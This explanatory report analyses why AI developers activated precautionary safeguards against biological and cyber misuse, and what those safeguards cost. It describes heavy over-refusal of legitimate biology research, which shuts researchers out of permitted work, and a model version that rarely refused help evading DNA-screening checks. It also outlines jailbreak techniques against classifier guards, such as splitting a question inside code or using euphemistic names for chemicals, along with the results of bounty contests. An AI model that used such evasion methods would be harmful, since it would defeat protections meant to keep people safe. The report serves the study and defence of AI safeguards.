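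The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the most successful tester at breaking the safeguards. OpenAI gave it confidential information that ordinary attackers would not have, including the monitor's reasoning, and over four rounds of testing it found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI said it had patched all seven, but it had yet to give the institute the updated system for further testing when it published the card.

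OpenAI gave much less detail about protecting the model's weights from theft. It named general measures, such as access control and limits on outgoing data, but gave no figures. Anthropic had at least given the number of controls it added and the share of its staff working on security. Outsiders can partly judge whether OpenAI's protections against misuse were adequate, but they can say very little about its security.

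OpenAI also planned to give vetted users in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version that would still block help with weapons. By October 2026 it was using trust-based access for a model built for the life sciences, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

### How precaution became routine

OpenAI made its second precautionary designation in August 2025, with GPT-5. It again had no definitive evidence, and it described the model as still on the cusp. OpenAI said it was applying the designation "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable, whereas in July it had pointed to an improvement in the model itself.

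SecureBio found the unprotected version of GPT-5 broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in June, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed that GPT-5 posed a new danger. On SecureBio's virology test, for example, the released versions of GPT-5 and o3 scored 41.4 and 42.0 per cent, while human experts scored 22.6 per cent.

So OpenAI gave different designations, within two months, to two models with about the same ability in biology. It may have started applying the safeguards to its top models by default, without needing a test result to justify them. Less generously, o3 may already have been in the ambiguous range and should have had the designation from the start. Both explanations may be true. OpenAI's July statement that its previous models were on the cusp supports the second, although o3 did have early versions of the safeguards. The o3 decision is probably the first place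 to look for threshold avoidance in OpenAI's biology decisions.

By 2026 OpenAI had turned the decision into something closer to a procedure. It ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared each score with an "indicative threshold" based on the performance of strong human experts. In July 2026 it applied this to the three models in the GPT-5.6 family, and in September to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give these scores:

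| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6, best model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1% (refusals counted as correct) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

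In both cases the models passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat them "precautionarily" as High. It added that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. It also suspected that two of the three passed tests had become too easy to be informative.

The tacit knowledge result also shows that the safeguards have made the capability harder to measure. GPT-6 Astra refused many of the questions, and it passed only because OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. This scoring is cautious because it gives the highest result the model could have achieved. A company that wanted to play down the model's capability could have reported only the 63.3 per cent it scored without this adjustment.

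The GPT-5.6 decision also covered Terra and Luna, the two smaller and cheaper models in the family. OpenAI had never before designated the smaller members of a model family as High. SecureBio assessed that the largest model, Sol, could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. These experts are not the novices the High threshold describes.

OpenAI came closest to a definite finding in the GPT-6 Astra card. In the summary, it said it had "determined" that Astra reached High in biology and chemistry, but a few paragraphs later it said it was treating the model as High as a precaution and that further studies could change its mind. These statements don't fit together well, because a company that has determined that a model is High doesn't need to treat it that way as a precaution. The second statement matches the evidence better. OpenAI had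 been working on laboratory studies with novices since at least June 2025, and in September 2026 it was still waiting for such studies to settle the question.

OpenAI also had little practical need to determine whether Astra had reached High or only might have, since the safeguards would be the same in both cases. A firm finding that the models were below High would matter more, because OpenAI could then relax the safeguards.

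OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found mixed changes in biology, with no distinct jump over earlier models.

More worryingly, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model, running without the outer classifiers, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The outer layers would have compensated for the model's missing refusals, but the episode shows that a safeguard can weaken from one model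 to the next while the High designation stays the same.

### The first High designation in cybersecurity

OpenAI applied the High level to cybersecurity later than to biology because its models took longer to reach that level. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent failed both simulated network attacks that OpenAI set it, even with hints, and GPT-5 also stayed below the threshold. The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, followed by GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 Thinking and the GPT-5.6 family.

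A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI has been more willing to say that its models meet the definition of High in cybersecurity than in biology. This is partly because a company can let a model attack software on an isolated machine and see whether it gets in, whereas in biology it has to rely on substitutes for a direct test. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7 per cent of 63 hacking challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had seldom solved. OpenAI wrote that the two smaller GPT-5.6 models also "do reach our High threshold", without mentioning precaution.

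It is harder for a developer to remain unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in cybersecurity than in biology. When OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it could cite the model's actions as evidence, while its case for High in biology still rested on written tests.

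## Did the companies' own rules leave them a choice?

The simplest explanation for the 2025 activations, that the companies were following their own policies, fits Anthropic but not OpenAI. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards whenever the company couldn't show that a model fell short of a threshold, so unclear test results left it no choice. OpenAI took the same step without such a rule.

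### What Anthropic had to show

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required staff to justify using only ordinary safeguards for a model. Once a model was due for a full assessment, they had to show that it was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even allowing for ordinary improvements in the tools and techniques outsiders could use with it.

Anthropic had to argue, in a written report to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, that the model was still far enough from the threshold. If they were convinced, the model stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic promised that it would otherwise "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" by applying ASL-3 and then making the same kind of argument about the next threshold, to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4.

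The executives therefore had to decide only whether staff had made the case that a model was still well short of the threshold, not whether it had crossed it. In a footnote, Anthropic closely anticipated the situation of May 2025, saying it expected there might be a long period when models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk "to our satisfaction".

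Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2024, having previously relied on tests specified in advance. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The revision made the burden of proof explicit, but it also meant that two executives would judge an argument about safety, where previously a test score had settled the question.

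### What OpenAI had to find

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models that reach the High threshold. After the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group has three main options. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. It can find that the model has not crossed it, an option the framework describes for models that stay below the warning scores. Or, if it needs more evidence, it can ask for research that takes longer than the automated tests.

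OpenAI did not promise to treat a model as High while that research was under way, and it did not say whether a launch would have to wait for the results. A cautious group could recommend safeguards in the meantime, but a less cautious one could order a study that might take a year and still regard the model as below High while it ran.

The group is also not very independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without their participation. The board can reverse a decision, which is the main formal check.

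The two approaches differ as follows, in simplified form.

| | Act once the model is shown to be over the line | Act unless the model is shown to be under it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of low capability | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |
| Unclear evidence | Ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| Strong evidence of high capability | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
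| What weak testing does | Helps the developer avoid stronger safeguards | Leaves the developer needing stronger safeguards |

Suppose executives think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is over the line. That is far from a demonstration that it has crossed, and just as far from a demonstration that it hasn't, so the choice of rule settles the matter. (Neither company published a percentage.)

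The bottom row matters most for threshold avoidance. If a developer has to act only on proof of danger, it benefits from knowing little and faces no penalty for careless testing. Anthropic's rule reversed this incentive, at least on paper, because a company that tested badly would have no argument to put in its report. The drawback is false alarms. If the evidence stays unclear for years, a developer under this rule will spend those years running safeguards it may not need.

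### Why quick tests stopped being reassuring

In biology, the evidence has stayed ambiguous. Until about 2025, companies could use written tests to help rule out danger, because a model that knew less than a trained biologist was unlikely to turn a novice into one.

Models then began to outscore expert biologists on some tests. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of questions. The best score on a text-only virology test more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult tests.

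Novices can use much of this knowledge, at least in computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology up to 13 hours to solve hard problems. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On many tests, however, the models did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

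A developer can't infer from these results that a novice could make a weapon. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the necessary skill is also manual, so a person can read perfect instructions for keeping cells alive and still contaminate them.

### The laboratory trial

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real cells and chemicals. It didn't name the trial, but it was very probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run that trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for it. But Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, dated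 six days after the paper, described the results as forthcoming, which doesn't quite fit.

Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from the three companies, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. From late June to late August 2025, both groups attended 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on harmless tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

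The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing a result like this. The figures are statistically compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

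The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

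The trial turned out to be too small. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It still gives fairly good evidence against mid-2025 models having a very large effect on the success of people like the participants.

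These figures don't decisively support either returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 or keeping it at ASL-3. One could argue for ASL-2 because the top of the pooled range, 2.62, is below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for its own uplift trial, although that limit applied to marks for a written plan and not to success in the laboratory. One could argue for ASL-3 because the participants had eight weeks, whereas Anthropic defines the threshold in terms of an attacker with funding and up to a year. In addition, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 recorded steps.

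The result also came late. Participants started with Claude Opus 4 and other models of its generation, then got access to GPT-5 partway through and to Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so even a clear result would have been about models that customers were replacing with newer ones.

METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a personal account by one of the trial's organisers, explains the delay. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The shortage of people able to run such a trial was a bigger obstacle than money, since a widely used set of biology questions cost even more, an estimated $2.9 million.

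This trial was quick by medical standards. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial of medical AI tested a model released 21 months earlier. The gap for Opus 4 was about nine months, which was still too long for the trial to inform the decision in May 2025.

The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quick tests, and advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them. This is sensible for a model that runs on a company's own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards later, but it would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

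A developer can also interpret weak evidence in its own favour. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares plans that novices wrote with the company's Beam model and with Kimi K3, another developer's model. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small, that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant's result was an outlier. It nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices "material bio uplift". A trial that small can easily miss an effect, so it can't rule one out. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a result like this could not by itself have justified keeping ordinary safeguards.

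### How much the rule explains

There is good reason to think Anthropic's own rule led it to activate the safeguards. Karnofsky says the company did so because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, which is the test the rule sets. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have kept Opus 4 under ASL-2 for all of that time without breaking a promise.

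The policy also had an effect before there were results to interpret. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without a policy like this. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy required robust protection, and they needed help from teams across the company that had other priorities. A published goal that leadership supported made it harder for those teams to put the work off.

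The weakness in this explanation is that Anthropic interpreted its own rule. The standard depended on words such as "unlikely" and "sufficiently", and the two executives who applied it also had the final say wherever the policy was unintentionally ambiguous. Anthropic kept its detailed list of worrying weapons capabilities confidential but planned to share it with government institutes and other developers. It promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would check only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were correct.

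With that much discretion, Anthropic could have argued that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, as it did for Sonnet 4. When it announced the activation, Anthropic described it as a choice, saying it had "proactively decided" to use ASL-3 and that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". It had made the decision months earlier, before testing the finished model, so the later failure to rule out the threshold can't have caused it, although staff may well have expected that failure.

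The rule probably made it harder, but not impossible, to avoid stronger safeguards. To keep Opus 4 under ASL-2, somebody would have had to write down why the model was safe, and executives would have had to share that argument with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff would have seen at least a summary and could have reported a breach anonymously. A weak argument can still pass these checks, but making one is riskier than simply saying that nobody has shown the model crossed the threshold.

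Rule-following explains OpenAI's decision less well. OpenAI had no written duty to act on unclear evidence. Under its framework, it could easily have defended classing ChatGPT agent as below High, or ordering more laboratory research and leaving the classification open. It treated the model as High anyway and activated its safeguards, so a written duty to act on unclear evidence can't be necessary for precautionary activation.

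The 2025 decisions can't show how strongly the rule bound Anthropic, because the company already had the safeguards and was willing to use them. A better test would be a model with equally unclear results whose required safeguards were missing or extremely expensive. The company would hold the model back or pay for the safeguards if the rule was binding, but would start to accept weaker evidence that the model was below the threshold if its own interpretation of the rule decided the outcome. Anthropic later used staff judgement to rule out that its research-automation thresholds had been crossed, which allows a comparison of this kind.

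Internal records could also help show whether the rule constrained the decision. If executives rejected a draft report recommending ASL-2 because its argument was too weak, that would be strong evidence that it did. Strong evidence against would be a record that the company changed the pass mark after the results came in.

### A weak case for action by others

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help it persuade governments and other developers to act. In February 2026 it wrote that this had mostly not happened, and that uncertainty about its own models left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

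The requirement to prove a model safe helped inside Anthropic but was of little use outside it. The company could restrict itself because it had failed to prove that a model was safe, but a government considering the same restrictions for every developer will usually want evidence of danger, which Anthropic lacked. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to win support for worldwide action. He expects companies to spend a long time between those two points, and fears that a developer that paused alone during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm.

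Better evidence might not have changed much. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety, and officials who wanted fewer rules might have ignored a definite finding too. Precaution had some success as an example, since Anthropic notes that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons.

Seeing the wet-lab trial's result and one another's predictions brought forecasters' estimates of biological risk noticeably closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. But METR adds that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk, which would have done little to help Anthropic persuade a government to act.

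## How much did the safeguards cost, and how much had already been paid?

A company can follow or exceed its own rule much more easily when doing so is cheap. When Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide about their 2025 models, both already had working safeguards, and the remaining expense was fairly small. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gave no figures. It also had a reason to make ASL-3 look affordable, because it was explaining in the same post why it might not be able to afford the higher levels. Published research makes Anthropic's claim believable for computing costs but leaves out many of the other costs.

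### What the guards cost to run

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design behind Anthropic's classifier guards. The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the guards should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category on the list, and the researchers create more examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreaks.

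They use the results to train two classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set level, the system cuts the answer off.

Setting that level low stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. Anthropic's first prototype was extremely strict. In a contest with rewards of up to $15,000, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak against it, and none got even moderately detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

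For the next version, the team lengthened the list of permitted topics, reset the cut-off levels and built the guards from a smaller, cheaper model. It tested them on questions about chemical weapons. In an automated test, the guards cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's own summary of the work. They added 23.7 per cent to the computing cost of answering users and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

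The rise in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the improved method to a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74 per cent.

The 23.7 per cent is a share of the cost of running the model for users, which excludes training and salaries. A guard of a given size adds a smaller percentage to the running cost of a more expensive model, so the share for Claude Opus 4 may have been lower. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said only that its tests pointed to a "moderate" overhead.

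The computing power needed for the safeguards later fell steeply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the older design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that a classifier checking only the answer would not detect them. The researchers first responded with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the question, which worked better but used 50% more computing power.

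The researchers reduced the computation needed by checking traffic in two stages. In the final design, a probe that takes very little computation checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. In an example based on openly available models, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. For the suspicious traffic, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. OpenAI's first check, which also took little computation, looked for biology as a topic rather than for signs of an attack.

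| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate guards for question and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One guard reading both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then large guard | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large guard | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers found 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious vulnerabilities in the four designs. These numbers are so small that chance may explain much of the difference in robustness, but the saving in computing doesn't depend on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1 per cent for Opus 4's traffic.

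Anthropic also advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 chemical weapons test to 0.05 per cent with the new system. In the closer comparison in the table, however, refusals fell by just under a third.

Anthropic didn't yet have the system with 1 per cent overhead when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the later savings can't explain that decision. They may help explain why it kept the safeguards and eventually extended them to small, cheap models, for which an overhead of 20 per cent or more would have been harder to accept.

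### Staff, security and the meaning of "robust"

The research papers contain little information about salaries, which probably cost much more than the contests. Anthropic paid the participants in its contest a total of $95,000. Sharma and colleagues' paper has about 40 authors, although they won't all have worked on it full time.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes several continuing expenses. The company pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A skilled tester might need about 50 hours to find a good one, which makes the top reward about $520 an hour. Anthropic also pays outside monitoring firms, and its staff manually vet every customer who asks for an exemption from the safeguards. Fixing a fundamental flaw in the classifiers could take engineers weeks or months.

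Security probably cost more, since about one employee in twenty worked on it. But not all of that spending was due to ASL-3, because a company whose main asset is its model weights would want to protect them from competitors even if the model were harmless. Anthropic also found that limiting outbound data forced it to learn how data moved through its systems, which made it better at detecting other attacks. It used Claude to help review routine code changes so that the additional checks would slow its engineers less.

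Anthropic could also limit the burden of the safeguards to some extent, because it decided what the standard required. ASL-3 requires protection that is "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, but rejected those that would require "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits".

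This interpretation is defensible, because no company could meet a standard that demanded perfect safeguards. But it makes the finding of "reasonable costs" less impressive, since Anthropic had already ruled out unreasonable costs when it interpreted the standard.

Anthropic made a similar trade-off with the guards it put into production. They were smaller than the guards in an earlier public challenge and designed to raise fewer false alarms, but Anthropic warned that they might therefore be less robust. In the challenge, 339 people got past the guards on the first question, but only four got past them on all eight, and each of those four needed at least 33 hours.

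### Blocked biologists

A safeguard can refuse few requests overall and still place a heavy burden on a small group of people. Suppose, for illustration, that working biologists send 10 of every 10,000 requests. A safeguard that blocked half of those requests and nothing else would refuse only 0.05 per cent of all traffic.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a much more severe restriction. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help an attacker, so this was not a precaution in the 2025 sense. The company knew that the broad guard would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general release by "weeks or months".

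In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a narrower guard that cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. Patients could now ask about lab results, and students could ask about ordinary biology. But the system still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their work. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the system kept diverting life-science research questions after the next release.

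Blocking this much biology doesn't always provide a matching gain in safety. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of 16 combinations of models and the software around them, found that the models often refused routine biology tasks but missed many concealed threats. The researchers think refusals depend on the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it. A harmless task may be refused because it contains an alarming word, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file gets through. They also found large differences between providers, which they attribute to a lack of agreement about how much research is worth giving up for safety.

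The safeguards also inconvenience people outside biology. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* advises users to avoid encoded text, including the strings of characters that programmers use to identify versions of their code, because it can look like a disguised request.

Both companies responded by giving vetted researchers more access. Biologists can now apply to use Anthropic's more capable Mythos models through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it built with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI began with selected institutions that already had service agreements with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's ordinary safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". OpenAI also offers vetted organisations a tier that requires them to describe themselves and their intended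 use, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. In April 2026, it launched a model built for the life sciences, but only for selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

These programmes require staff time from companies and paperwork from applicants, and they suit large institutions best. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an academic complains that ordinary university researchers get blanket refusals while selected organisations get access, and says the problem is worse for scientists in Brazil and other countries. We can't tell from one complaint how common this is, but a programme limited to institutions with contracts will miss many legitimate researchers. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) observes that some companies'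 policies are slowing public access to AI agents that can use biological software.

Researchers bear much of this burden. A company may lose some subscriptions or a drug firm's business, but it doesn't bear the loss when a treatment arrives a year late. Its accounts could therefore show a reasonable cost even if the harm to science were much greater.

### Money already spent

By May 2025, Anthropic had paid for most of the research behind its safeguards, and it had published the classifier paper in January. OpenAI also had early safeguards running before it released ChatGPT agent.

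A sunk cost is money that a company has spent and can't recover. A rational company deciding whether to protect a new model ignores sunk costs and considers only the marginal cost, the extra amount it would spend to protect that model. But past spending still affects the decision when it lowers the marginal cost. Anthropic could reuse the constitution, training data, trained classifiers and security controls from its earlier work, so its marginal cost was low.

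Some of the continuing expenses also hardly depend on how many models a company protects. Once Anthropic has a security team, a bounty programme and contracts with outside firms, protecting another model adds little to their cost. It does require more computing and some adaptation and testing, and it leads to more blocked requests. The 2025 guards were separate from the model they protected, so Anthropic could move them from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4. The 2026 probe reads the main model's internal numbers, so developers have to train a new one for each model, but a probe this simple should take little computing to train.

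Low marginal cost explains fairly well why Anthropic was willing to use the safeguards in 2025, but the company had built them largely because of its policy. The policy and the low cost are parts of one explanation, because the policy led to the spending that later made it easy to follow. A company determined to avoid thresholds could most easily have done so in 2024, by putting off building the safeguards.

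Once a safeguard is finished, the company also faces pressure to use it. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that missing a published standard is embarrassing. If so, leaving a working safeguard switched off would be more embarrassing, because the company could no longer say that it needed more time. The people who built the safeguard will usually want to see it used, and they are well placed to argue for it.

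The companies may have activated safeguards partly because they had already paid for them, which would be an example of the sunk cost fallacy. But there is also a good reason to activate a finished system early, because real traffic shows engineers where the safeguards fail. This is consistent with both companies saying in 2025 that they wanted to be ready early. Neither company has published enough about its internal discussions to show how much the wish to use finished work influenced its decision.

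### A simple model of the decision

The following inequality combines these costs with the possible benefits. It is this reference's own simplification, and neither company is known to have used anything like it. A developer gains by activating safeguards when

c + D < pL + G + E

The terms are:

- c, the cost of running the safeguards, including customers lost to false alarms
- D, the cost of delaying the launch until the safeguards are ready
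- p, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold
- L, the developer's loss if the model has crossed the threshold and has no protection
- G, the gain in standing with customers, lawmakers and the public
- E, the cost of further testing that activation makes unnecessary before launch, including any delay it would cause.

To keep things simple, the model assumes that the safeguards prevent the whole of L, which no real safeguards would.

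The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars. L is 500, G is 5, and each month of delay costs 50.

| Situation | c | D | E | Activating pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Crude safeguards ready, with many false alarms | 70 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Good safeguards two months away | 20 | 100 | 0 | 23% |
| Good safeguards a year away | 20 | 600 | 0 | No value of p is enough |
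| Safeguards ready, and activation saves a month of testing | 20 | 0 | 50 | Pays even at 0% |

When the safeguards are ready, the developer compares 20 with 500p + 5, so activating them is the better choice once p is above 3 per cent. Few people looking at the test results for Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent could have been confident that p was below 3 per cent. On these numbers, even a developer that isn't especially virtuous has reason to activate safeguards on unclear evidence.

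If the safeguards are a year away, activating them costs 620. Even if the developer is certain that the model has crossed the threshold, the benefits are only 505. By its own accounting, the developer would do better to release the model without them, so it has a strong reason to argue that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model has crossed the capability threshold. It would activate safeguards that were ready, accept crude ones, and wait two months for good ones, but it would not wait a year. The evidence about the model is the same in each case, so the decisions differ only because of the engineering schedule.

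The crude safeguards resemble Anthropic's choice for Fable 5. The company blocked nearly all biology, accepting a high c to avoid D, and then lowered c over the following weeks. In the table, the crude safeguards cost 70, compared with 120 for waiting two months, and the difference would grow as false alarms fell. Counting the full cost to blocked researchers would make the crude safeguards compare less favorably.

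The result also depends heavily on L. Most victims of an epidemic would have no connection to the company, and a developer might expect to bear only part of the harm through lawsuits, lost business or its own conscience. If it counted L as 50 instead of 500, it would activate even ready safeguards only when p was above 30 per cent. So we can't tell from the 2025 decisions alone whether the companies took the possible harm very seriously or whether activating the safeguards cost them very little.

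### When precaution is faster

The last row of the table shows how activating safeguards can bring a launch forward. Anthropic wrote in its activation report that, as models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status." By activating the safeguards, Anthropic could sell Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them.

In the invented example, one month of further testing costs 50 and the safeguards cost 20, so activating the safeguards saves 30 even if the developer is sure the model is harmless. Anthropic's actual saving with Opus 4 could have been much larger. If Anthropic had delayed the model to wait for evidence like the wet-lab trial's, which took more than a year to produce, competitors would have overtaken it before it went on sale.

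How much testing a developer saves by activating safeguards early depends on its rules. Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was safe before releasing it under ordinary safeguards. Once the quick tests stopped being reassuring, that would have taken slower and more expensive ones, so activating stronger safeguards may have saved a lot of testing. OpenAI had no such rule and could have launched ChatGPT agent as below High without further tests, so its early safeguards would have saved almost none. Saving time is therefore a better explanation for Anthropic's decision than for OpenAI's.

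This explanation has limits even for Anthropic. With ASL-3 in place, Anthropic still had to confirm that Opus 4 didn't need stronger safeguards, and it also tested the model at length against the lower threshold. It didn't list a faster launch among its reasons for activating ASL-3.

The Fable 5 decision makes the motive more plausible, because Anthropic openly weighed whether to use a broad safeguard or delay the launch by weeks or months. The delay would have been for improving the safeguards, not testing the model, but the decision shows that Anthropic considers its launch schedule when it chooses how to protect a model.

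Activation also gives a developer less commercial reason to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are running, a definite answer benefits the developer mainly if it allows the safeguards to be switched off, which would save only about 1 per cent in computing costs. The answer would be more useful to governments and to other developers deciding whether they need similar safeguards. Anthropic still supported the wet-lab trial, but it no longer needed the result to sell its models.

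## What did the companies stand to gain with the public and with lawmakers?

Once a developer has built its safeguards, even a small benefit can justify using them. In the hypothetical example above, better standing with customers, lawmakers and the public, if worth more than $20 million, would have justified activation even for a model the developer knew to be harmless. Neither company has published an estimate of this benefit, but both had an obvious interest in looking careful. Critics suspect they also wanted to advertise the power of their models or burden competitors.

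### When caution is convincing

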